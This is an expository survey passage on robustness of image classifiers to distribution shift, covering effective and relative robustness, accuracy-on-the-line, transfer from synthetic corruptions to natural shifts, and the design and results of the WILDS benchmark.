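A high ρ does not make an intervention useful. A method could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the line, if the shifted accuracy falls by less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model f' with the model f it was derived from:

τ(f') = acc2(f') − acc2(f)

The two measures are connected. Since acc2 equals β(acc1) + ρ for any model,

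τ(f') = [ β(acc1(f')) − β(acc1(f)) ] + [ ρ(f') − ρ(f) ]

The first bracket is movement along the line, which comes from a change in ordinary accuracy. The second is movement away from it.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, can give a positive ρ with a negative τ. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, acc1 is accuracy on the anchor frames and acc2 is accuracy on the worst nearby frames. Adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 have an average ρ of +4.3 points and an average τ of −8.5 points on this benchmark. On average, their accuracy on the worst frames is higher than their anchor accuracy predicts but lower than that of an ordinary ResNet-50. On YTBB-Robust, the average ρ is +3.9 points and the average τ is −0.7 points.

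CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another, has the opposite result. It raises ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 78.6%. By the simple ImageNetV2 line, that should add about 2.7 points under shift. But ρ falls by 0.3, from −0.8 to −1.1, so τ is roughly +2.4. The CutMix model is more accurate on the new images, but any other method that raised ordinary accuracy by the same amount should have helped at least as much.

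An intervention therefore needs a positive ρ to count as a remedy for the shift, and a positive τ to be worth applying. Someone who is only choosing between finished models can ignore ρ and τ and pick the model with the highest acc2, which in the first example is model B, even though it is less robust.

### The testbed of 204 models

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions, making about a billion predictions. They released the code and data so that others could add models and datasets. They count 78 standard models, 86 with a robustness intervention and 30 trained on substantially more data, but these total 194, ten fewer than the 204 evaluated. Most of the test conditions are synthetic corruptions at five severities each. The corrupted images include versions saved as JPEG files and versions kept in memory, because compression can change the scores.

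There are seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, and two from each of the video sets. For each video set, one shift compares ordinary ImageNet images with the anchor frames, and the other compares the anchor frames with the worst nearby frames. When a shifted set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, acc1 is accuracy on ImageNet images of those same classes. Otherwise a model could seem to gain or lose accuracy because the classes it covers are easier or harder than the rest.

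On the four shifts between datasets, ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well. The table gives r², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a linear fit on ordinary accuracy explains.

| Shifted test set | r² |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.95 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.83 |

Taori and colleagues attribute the weaker fit on YTBB-Robust to categories that don't match ImageNet's well, and possibly to the small size of the video sets. The standard models range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, so years of new network designs raised accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets, but left accuracy under shift about where standard accuracy would predict.

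### Models trained on more data

Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the main ones above the line had trained on far more data than ImageNet provides. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of +2.1 points. ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram pictures reached about +1.5, and the Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, which used Google's internal JFT-300M collection, reached +1.1.

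These gains are small. EfficientNet-L2 loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 that the line predicts. The gains are also not far outside the usual scatter, since standard models with more than 80% accuracy on ImageNet, such as PNASNet and Inception-v4, have ρ between about −0.6 and +0.5. The Instagram result is more convincing because four networks of different sizes are all 1.3 to 1.6 points above the line.

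Training on more data did not always help. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M had a ρ of −0.23. Five BiT-M networks trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes had values from −0.3 to −1.4, although the model with the highest gain was trained on part of that collection.

To test the effect of quantity alone, Taori and colleagues trained networks on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the ImageNet training set. Accuracy fell, but ρ on ImageNetV2 did not change. It also did not change when they kept only 500, 250 or 125 of the classes and tested on the 125 that all the networks had learned. A random half of ImageNet has the same kinds of picture as the whole, so this experiment gives little evidence about the effect of adding pictures from a new source. They also suggest that extra data might only begin to help once ordinary accuracy is nearly saturated, a range that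 networks trained on subsets of ImageNet cannot reach.

On ImageNet-R the gains were much larger, up to 29.1 points. But the extra training images may include drawings and cartoons, which ImageNet leaves out. If so, ImageNet-R is less of a shift for those models than for the standard models that define β. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes a baseline that accounts for this.

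### How general is the line?

Effective robustness only makes sense where ordinary models follow a stable trend. On ImageNet-A, the trend bends at ResNet-50, so Taori and colleagues fit one line to models less accurate than ResNet-50 and another to more accurate ones.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the trend more widely, with more than 3,000 trained models. They included nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods that predate modern networks, and varied the settings, the length of training and the amount of data. Some of their results, on the probit scale, are:

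| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a later replica | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same test images with fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
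| Wildlife photographs, no pretraining | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

For the wildlife photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. The same network could therefore have a positive ρ measured against one line and a ρ near zero measured against the other.

Older theory does not predict such lines. It bounds the gap, |acc1 − acc2| ≤ d(P, Q), where d is some distance between the two distributions, and any pattern within that band is possible. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified case in which a line does appear. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in many dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in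 a random direction. In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so the push hardly matters, and

Φ⁻¹(acc2) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc1)

Every linear classifier then lies close to the same line. The argument fails if the direction is not random with respect to the classifier, for example because the pretraining data contained information about the shift. It can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds and not just their size.

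Gaussian noise seems to be a case of the second kind, because it affects every pixel independently, while neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to vary together. R² is only 0.44 on CIFAR-10 images with such noise, but it rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the images. This fits the theory, although a model of two round clouds leaves out most of what distinguishes real photographs.

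### Weak and reversed trends

The trend disappears on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the classifier must detect tumours on slides from a hospital not in the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is random guessing, to 95% on the new one. Any β fitted to these models would give some standard models a large positive ρ and others a large negative one.

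*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports a reversed trend in the same data. The researchers took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining. They retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, using ten new seeds, to produce 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all ten networks, accuracy on the familiar hospitals and accuracy on the new one moved in opposite directions as the number of passes changed. Accuracy on the familiar hospitals varied only within a narrow range, but a second method, which forces classifiers to rely on different features, widened that range and made the reversal clear. The researchers also found reversals, to different extents, on four of five other datasets.

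A spurious correlation can produce this pattern. If cows stand on grass and camels on sand in the training data, and the shifted data swaps the two backgrounds, then the more a classifier relies on the background, the better it does on the training data and the worse it does on the shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also reverse the trend.

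Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed reversals because they sampled too narrow a range of models. When they plotted all ten networks together but kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band and the reversal was no longer visible. This is a fair criticism of studies that include only models with top ID accuracy. It is less convincing against the CIFAR-10 and satellite results, because Miller and colleagues varied the length of training there and the models stayed on the line. Teney and colleagues also place ImageNetV2 among the mildest shifts, where ordinary accuracy closely tracks shifted accuracy. The ImageNetV2 values of ρ are therefore well supported, but a researcher with a new dataset needs to plot many models before using the measure. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a partial check that needs no labels, because the rate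 at which pairs of networks agree tends to follow a line where accuracy does.

### One name for two measures

Researchers also control for ordinary accuracy outside image classification. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, removes the part of each shifted score that in-domain performance predicts before comparing results across test sets. Ponnock, however, uses "effective robustness" to mean a plain ratio, acc2 / acc1, and notes that this conflicts with the earlier definition, which does correct for ordinary accuracy.

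The ratio still depends on ordinary accuracy. On the simple ImageNetV2 line, a model with 60% ordinary accuracy should score 46.4% on ImageNetV2, and one with 80% should score 68.6%. Both have a ρ of zero, but their ratios are 0.77 and 0.86. The two measures rank models the same way when their ordinary accuracy is equal, as it is or nearly is in Ponnock's main comparisons. When ordinary accuracy differs, the measures can move in opposite directions. Across 15 of Ponnock's training runs, the ratio rose with the length of training (a correlation of 0.978), while effective robustness as Taori and colleagues define it fell.

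## Do gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to natural shifts?

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ImageNet-C many varied corruptions in the hope that progress on them would indicate better robustness in general. This would save a lot of work, because synthetic shifts are much easier to produce than natural ones. Later research suggests they were partly right. Some training methods that do well on ImageNet-C also help with drawings and blurry photographs, but they help little with a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, with household objects at odd angles, or with shop fronts in another country.

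### The case against transfer

Taori and colleagues calculated effective robustness, the accuracy under shift beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, for the models in their testbed that had a robustness intervention or extra training data. Robustness to corruptions carried over only weakly to ImageNetV2. The correlation between effective robustness on corrupted images and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one explains about 6% of the variation in the other. With adversarial attacks in place of corruptions, the correlation was −0.05.

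They also compared every natural shift in the testbed with each corruption individually. The table gives some of these correlations. The ImageNetV2 figures differ by 0.01 from those above because they come from a separate calculation.

| Natural shift | All corruptions | Adversarial attacks | Brightness | Gaussian blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
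| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor frames | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| YTBB-Robust, anchor frames | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst frames | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst frames | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.62 |

Robustness to synthetic corruptions hardly predicts robustness on ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, but it predicts robustness on video a fair amount. Taori and colleagues describe robustness on the worst video frames as largely uncorrelated with synthetic robustness, except for robustness to adversarial attacks, but the correlations of 0.65 and 0.52 in their table don't fit that description.

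The correlation on ImageNetV2 may also be weak because the differences between models there are too small for any measure to predict very well. Most of the models have a ρ within two points of zero, and with 10,000 images, chance alone can move a score by about half a point. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because none of the interventions put a model far above the line.

Results on brightness and Gaussian blur predict results on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet better than the average over all corruptions does. This may be partly due to how the images were prepared. The single-corruption figures in the table come from the published ImageNet-C files, which are compressed JPEGs. When Taori and colleagues applied the brightness change with their own code and kept the images in memory, its correlation with ObjectNet fell from 0.48 to 0.11.

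Training on a corruption doesn't necessarily make a network more robust to natural shifts, even if accuracy on that corruption predicts such robustness. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness (ρ) to natural shifts between datasets. One network trained on changes in colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy on images altered in that way, compared with 12 for an ordinary network. But on video, its accuracy still fell 18 points from the anchor frame to the worst frame, compared with 19 for the ordinary network.

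Training a ResNet-50 on motion blur gave it a ρ of +1.5 on ImageNetV2, about the same as networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 67.5%. By the simple ImageNetV2 line, it should score about 7 points lower on that benchmark than an ordinary ResNet-50.

The main exception is YTBB-Robust's anchor frames, which come from YouTube videos. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images scored 6.3 points higher on them than an ordinary ResNet-50, with a ρ of +5.4. Training on Gaussian noise added 4.0 points, and training on pixelated images added 2.0. Taori and colleagues leave the reason open, though compressed video may resemble compressed photographs. The trend for ordinary models is also less precise on this test set, so a ρ of a few points is weaker evidence here than on ImageNetV2.

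### DeepAugment and the case for transfer

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues argued that synthetic gains do carry over. Much of their evidence comes from DeepAugment, a training method they introduced there. AugMix alters pictures with simple operations such as rotation. DeepAugment instead sends them through a deliberately damaged neural network:

1. Take a network whose input and output are both pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues used one that compresses and reconstructs a picture and one that enlarges it to a higher resolution.
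2. Distort the network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their sign. Distort the signals between its layers in similar ways.
3. Feed in a training image. The output still shows the object, but with unusual distortions.
4. Train the classifier on the distorted images together with the originals.

The method also works with untrained networks of random design, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on what the image networks have learned.

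Hendrycks and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-R, their collection of drawings and other renditions, and on Real Blurry Images, a new set of 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They collected the photographs by searching Flickr for ImageNet class names plus the word "blurry", so that they could compare the artificial blur in ImageNet-C with real blur. All the models in the table except ResNet-152 are versions of ResNet-50.

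| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | mCE (lower is better) | ImageNet-R accuracy (%) | Accuracy on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 36.1 | 41.3 |
| Trained with speckle noise | 75.8 | 68.3 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| Trained with stylized images | 74.6 | 69.3 | 41.5 | 43.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 65.3 | 41.1 | 45.6 |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 42.2 | 45.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 53.6 | 46.8 | 48.3 |
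| Pretrained on about 14 million ImageNet images | 77.6 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 45.2 |
| Adversarially trained | 53.8 | 94.0 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 69.3 | 41.3 | 45.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix together added 10.7 points on ImageNet-R and 7.0 on the blurry photographs, while ordinary accuracy fell slightly, so better classification in general can't explain the gains. Better classification may explain much of the gain for ResNet-152, which did about as well as AugMix on the blurry photographs with no robustness intervention. The blurry-photograph test has only 1,000 images, so differences of a point or less on it mean little.

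Error fell much less on real blur than on artificial blur. The combined method reduced the average error across the four blurs in ImageNet-C by 20 points, from 65% to 45%, but reduced error on the real photographs by only 7 points. AugMix alone reduced error by 11 points on the artificial blurs and 4.3 on the real ones. The Flickr photographs may be difficult for reasons other than blur, and no sharp versions exist for comparison.

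Models with similar mCE can differ a lot on ImageNet-R, so the table supports a weaker conclusion than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who call their results "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks". Speckle noise and stylized images lowered mCE by about the same amount, but speckle noise added 1.8 points on ImageNet-R, while stylized images added 5.4. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection matched AugMix on mCE but added only 1.1 points on ImageNet-R, compared with AugMix's 5.0.

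"The Many Faces of Robustness" also reports that its new augmentation method, DeepAugment, outperforms pretraining on 1,000 times more labelled data. That is true on ImageNet-C, where a ResNeXt-101 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has a mean corruption error of 44.5 (lower is better), compared with 51.7 for the same network pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures. On ImageNet-R, the Instagram network is far more accurate, at 75.8% against 52.1%, though its training pictures probably included drawings like those in ImageNet-R.

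### Shop fronts and clothing

Hendrycks and colleagues built two more datasets in which they could change one condition at a time. StreetView StoreFronts contains Google Street View pictures of shop fronts, which a classifier sorts into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images were taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019 with a newer camera system. Each test set changes the year, the camera or the country.

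ResNet-50's error rose from 27.2% to at most 28.6% on images from an older camera or an earlier year, but to 56.7% on images of shops in France, where the buildings and shop designs look noticeably different. No training method helped much with the French images.

DeepFashion Remixed contains photographs of clothing. Each of its eight shifted test sets changes the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom. One picture can show several garments, so the score is mean average precision, with a maximum of 100.

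| Training of ResNet-50 | Shop fronts, ordinary accuracy (%) | Shop fronts in France, accuracy (%) | Clothing, ordinary score | Clothing, average shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 | 43.3 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| Speckle noise | 71.5 | 42.6 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| Stylized images | 70.1 | 40.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| AugMix | 73.4 | 44.6 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| DeepAugment | 69.5 | 40.9 | 79.7 | 56.3 |

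AugMix gained 2.8 points on unshifted clothing images and 2.2 on shifted ones, so it improved the classifier without making it more robust to the shift. On shop fronts in France, it gained 1.3 points, and about half of that gain also appeared on unshifted shop fronts. DeepAugment did worse than standard training on both the French and the unshifted shop fronts.

### Adversarial training on video and drawings

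Whether adversarial training helps on video depends on the measure. Taori and colleagues found that the adversarially trained models in their testbed had an average effective robustness (ρ) of +6.7 points on the worst frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +4.9 on those of YTBB-Robust. But the adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 had negative relative robustness (τ) on average (−8.5 and −0.7 points), so an ordinary ResNet-50 is usually the better choice, even for the worst frames.

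The gain in ρ is still informative. Neighbouring video frames differ only slightly, as do an image and its attacked copy, so resistance to attacks may carry over to video frames. It doesn't carry over to large, smooth changes. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested did worse than AlexNet on fog and contrast, with corruption errors of 118 and 111.

Results on ImageNet-R vary by method. That same ResNet-50 scored 4.7 points below an ordinary one. But Taori and colleagues found a ρ of +22.7 and a τ of +5.7 for an adversarially trained network with extra layers that remove noise from its internal signals. AdvProp, which normalizes attacked and ordinary images separately during training, produced the most accurate ImageNet-R model of those trained without extra data, with an accuracy of 57.8% and a ρ of +7.5. It is not yet known why training against tiny changes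 would help with drawings.

### What the dispute turns on

The two groups disagree less about the measurements than about what to conclude from them. Hendrycks and colleagues were responding to *When robustness doesn't promote robustness*, an early version of the other group's paper that covered ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Vid-Robust. They read it as claiming that interventions cannot help with natural shifts, which one counterexample is enough to refute. The final version claims only that robustness often transfers little or not at all from synthetic to natural shifts.

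Taori and colleagues also tested DeepAugment. Combined with AugMix, it had an effective robustness (ρ) on ImageNet-R of +10.2 points for ResNet-50 and +11.2 for ResNeXt-101, consistent with the 10.7-point gain its inventors reported. DeepAugment had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

Some of the apparent conflict in the wider literature comes from using raw accuracy. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour changes. Taori and colleagues found correlations of about 0.1 to 0.5 after correcting for ordinary accuracy. A better classifier does better on both tests, which produces a high correlation even if no robustness carries over. The two studies also prepared their video frames differently, so the correction may not account for the whole difference. Better ordinary accuracy can't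 explain the DeepAugment results, because ordinary accuracy barely changed there.

The answer depends on which natural shifts are tested. A reviewer of the paper by Taori and colleagues objected to using ImageNetV2 as the main example and preferred ObjectNet, which would have strengthened the case against transfer. The reviewer also suggested describing the chosen shifts more narrowly, as shifts to ImageNet-like images rather than to sketches, night scenes or bad weather. This is fair, because a finding about new photographs of ordinary objects doesn't settle what happens with drawings or fog.

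How closely the synthetic change resembles the natural one explains much of the pattern. DeepAugment, AugMix and stylized training all alter texture and fine detail, which also differ in drawings and blurry photographs. None of them adds French shop fronts to the training data of a network that has seen only American ones. But resemblance does not reliably predict which method will help most. Hendrycks and colleagues erased random rectangles from training pictures of clothing to imitate hidden garments. This raised the score on heavily hidden garments from 41.2 to 42.6, but stylized training, which hides nothing, raised it to 43.2.

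### Choosing better corruptions

A different selection of corruptions might predict natural shifts better. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped 40 corruptions by how much training on one helps with another. This gave six categories, including blurs, lighting changes and colour distortions. They then built thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared 21 models' accuracy drops on each benchmark with their drops on five natural shifts.

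Benchmarks correlated better with the natural shifts when their corruptions came from more categories. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six. With 18 corruptions, three from each category, the average rose to 0.75. Unequal numbers per category lowered it. The table compares these 18-corruption benchmarks with ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P.

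| Natural shift | Three corruptions from each category | ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.73 | 0.56–0.64 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.71 | 0.44–0.57 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.73 | 0.51–0.64 |
| ObjectNet | 0.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

These correlations are much higher than those of Taori and colleagues because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without correcting for ordinary accuracy. They say that their models have comparable ordinary accuracies, but the models range from ResNet-18, at about 70%, to a large network trained on Instagram pictures, at over 80%. The problem is worst on ImageNetV2, where ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy almost perfectly. A high correlation there may only mean that the drop on corrupted images also depends on ordinary accuracy. The advantage of varied corruptions on drawings is more convincing,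 but it also needs checking with ρ.

Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020), in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much information robustness scores add to ImageNet accuracy. They sorted 39 models into 12 groups by type and training method, then trained a simple classifier to identify a model's group from its scores. Most robustness scores improved identification only slightly over ImageNet accuracy, and scores from new datasets or video helped more than those derived from ImageNet. The test is rough because there are only about three models per group.

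They also found two ways to improve accuracy on natural shifts. Pretraining a large network on 13 million images instead of 1 million, for ten times as many steps, reduced errors by about 20 to 30% on most of the synthetic and natural tests. Testing at a better-chosen image resolution often helped substantially on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. It rarely helped on ImageNet-C, whose images are only 224 pixels wide, so a researcher who relied on that benchmark would have missed the improvement.

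### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

ImageNet-C's corruptions resemble real bad weather more than they resemble drawings or new photographs. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests semantic segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel, on artificially corrupted street scenes and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in adverse conditions. It finds that performance on the two is correlated. This supports transfer between similar kinds of damage, although general model quality could again account for part of the correlation.

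*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses synthetic images in which a shift increases gradually. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on an equal mix of these and ordinary ImageNet images did better on a shifted set of real images, without a significant loss on ImageNet. The study also found that model rankings under ImageNet-C's contrast corruption can depend on its severity. The model with the best average across severities may therefore not be the best at the severity a user expects.

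Ponnock found that training methods for vision transformers ranked differently on ImageNet-C and on natural shifts. On ImageNet-C, a fine-tuned network scored 0.755, a network trained from scratch scored 0.722, and three networks trained to copy another network's attention patterns scored 0.707 to 0.712. Ponnock cautions that the comparison includes only one fine-tuned network and one trained from scratch. Training time also matters, since one of the copying networks rose from 0.645 to 0.707 between the middle and the end of its training.

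### The answer for each shift

The evidence is strongest for ImageNet-R, where two groups obtained similar results. The result for real blur comes from one small test set. The correlations in the table are between effective robustness on corruptions and effective robustness on the natural shift. A dash means no correlation is available.

| Natural shift | Correlation | Effect of training methods | Do gains carry over? |
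|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | DeepAugment brings no effective robustness | Hardly |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | DeepAugment brings no effective robustness | No |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | Interventions make little difference | No |
| Video, anchor frames | 0.60 and 0.50 | Training on compression or noise helps on YTBB-Robust | Partly |
| Video, worst frames | 0.65 and 0.52 | Adversarial training raises ρ but usually lowers accuracy | Only relative to the trend |
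| ImageNet-R | 0.35 | DeepAugment and AugMix add 10.7 points | Yes, for varied augmentation |
| Real blurry photographs | – | DeepAugment and AugMix add 7.0 points | Yes, but by much less than on artificial blur |
| Shop fronts in France | – | AugMix adds 1.3 points, DeepAugment loses 2.4 | No |
| Clothing | – | Gains are no larger than on ordinary pictures | No |
| Street scenes in adverse conditions (segmentation) | – | Not a test of training methods; performance is correlated | Probably |

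## What does WILDS take from real deployments?

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets whose shifts come from actual uses of machine learning, such as running a tumour detector in a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Koh and colleagues took existing datasets from medicine, ecology and other fields and split them so that most of the test data come from new places, times or people. They then measured how much worse a model trained in the usual way performs under these shifts. Version 2.0 added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets but left the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so older results remain comparable.

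Koh and colleagues built WILDS because most existing benchmarks contain shifts that seldom arise in practice. One popular benchmark, for example, tests whether a classifier trained on cartoons works on photographs. ObjectNet uses real photographs, but the people who took them were told which camera angles to use. Koh and colleagues accept that such isolated shifts are easier to analyse, and they intend WILDS to complement the existing benchmarks. They worry that robustness to one kind of shift often fails to carry over to another, and they cite a method that improved robustness on a standard vision dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

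### Three admission criteria

A dataset had to meet three conditions:

1. The shift causes a large drop in the performance of standard models.
2. The split and the metric reflect a real situation. Koh and colleagues settled both with specialists in each field.
3. The training data come from several domains (hospitals or cameras, for example), and each example carries a label for its domain.

Koh and colleagues call the third condition "potential leverage". If every training slide came from one hospital, no training method could be expected to learn which features of a slide vary between hospitals, because the data would not show it. The condition also excludes some shifts that matter in practice. When a hospital abruptly changes a clinical procedure, older data may contain no information about how to handle the change.

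### Training and test sets as mixtures of domains

Every example in WILDS has an input x, a label y and a domain d. Like the groups in the definition of subpopulation shift, the domains have fixed distributions, which the training and test sets mix with different weights. The score is usually an average over the test data. The tumour dataset, a case of domain generalization, has ten slides from each of five hospitals. The fourth hospital is reserved for validation, so the weights, counted by slides, are (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) for training and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for testing. This setting does not require the fifth hospital to resemble the first three, so the task is feasible only if the domains are in fact similar.

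For subpopulation shift, the usual score is performance on the worst domain. Some datasets are hybrids, such as one whose test images are satellite photos from new years but familiar regions. A model always has access to domain labels during training but may receive only the input at test time.

Six of the ten datasets consist of images. The other four cover laboratory results for molecules (OGB-MolPCBA), toxic online comments (CivilComments), star ratings of product reviews (Amazon) and code completion (Py150).

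### Shifted data or harder data?

A model can do worse on new data simply because they are harder. This matters a lot in GlobalWheat, a set of 6,515 overhead photographs of wheat fields in 12 countries. A detector has to draw a box around every wheat head, the spike that holds the grain. The score for an image is the number of heads found, divided by the sum of heads found, heads missed and false boxes. The training photographs come from Europe and the test photographs from North America and Australia.

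A detector trained on the European images scored 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on the test images. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart, so even a detector trained in those regions might score well below 77%.

Write A(R, T) for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution R and tested on T. The drop then splits into two parts:

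A(P, P) − A(P, Q) = [A(P, P) − A(Q, Q)] + [A(Q, Q) − A(P, Q)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the two sets, and the second is the loss from training on the wrong distribution. Koh and colleagues call the left-hand side a train-to-train comparison, because the ID score comes from a model trained and tested on P. This comparison needs only one model for both scores, but it cannot separate the two brackets.

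Measuring the second bracket directly would require a training set from Q as large as the one from P, but none of the ten datasets has enough test-domain data for that. Where they can, Koh and colleagues use the mixed-to-test comparison as a compromise. They replace part of the training data with data from the test domains, train a second model on the mixture, and test both models on the remaining test data.

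For wheat, WILDS moved half of the test images into the training set and removed an equal number of European ones. On the other half of the test images, a detector trained on this mix scored 63.3%, and the one trained only on European images scored 49.6%. This 13.7-point gap is about half the 25.9 points in the train-to-train comparison. The true loss from the shift may be somewhat larger, because only about a quarter of the first detector's training images came from the test regions and it also had to fit the European images.

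The results for single fields separate the two causes more clearly. At one site in Maricopa, in the United States, the detector scored only 34.7% even after training on images from the same field. The images themselves are hard, partly because leaves hide many of the heads. In one set from Kansas, accuracy was 73.3% with local training images and 48.9% without them, so most of the trouble there comes from the shift. In Saskatoon, Canada, local images made almost no difference (78.3% against 77.1%).

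The table gives the main results for ordinary training and the comparison used for each ID score. The PovertyMap score is a correlation, and the others are percentages.

| Dataset | Metric | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
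| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Average accuracy | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
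| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

Six of the ten gaps lack the better control. For OGB-MolPCBA, the ID score comes from shuffling all the molecules and splitting them at random, so its test molecules differ from the official ones. For CivilComments and Amazon, Koh and colleagues compare the average with a low-scoring group or reviewer, which may be harder for any model. Even without the different metrics, the gaps in the table would therefore not be comparable with one another.

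### iWildCam: new cameras

Ecologists leave cameras in the wild to take a picture whenever they sense heat or movement. They typically train a classifier on photographs from existing cameras and then use it on photographs from new cameras. iWildCam has 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several parts of the world. Each photograph is labeled with one of 182 classes, including "empty", which covers about 35% of the pictures.

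Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, 243 to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. The ID test set has photographs from the training cameras on other days. The metric, macro F1, starts from a score for each class:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP is the number of pictures the model correctly assigns to it, FP is the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN is the number of pictures of that class it misses. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare antelope counts as much as a common turkey. Koh and colleagues chose it because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor.

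The size of the drop depends heavily on the metric. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet fell from 47.0 to 31.0 in macro F1 but only from 75.7% to 71.6% in accuracy, so much of the drop in macro F1 seems to be in uncommon species. Some of it may also come from the metric itself, since macro F1 covers only the classes present in each test set, and a rare species can be in one set and missing from the other.

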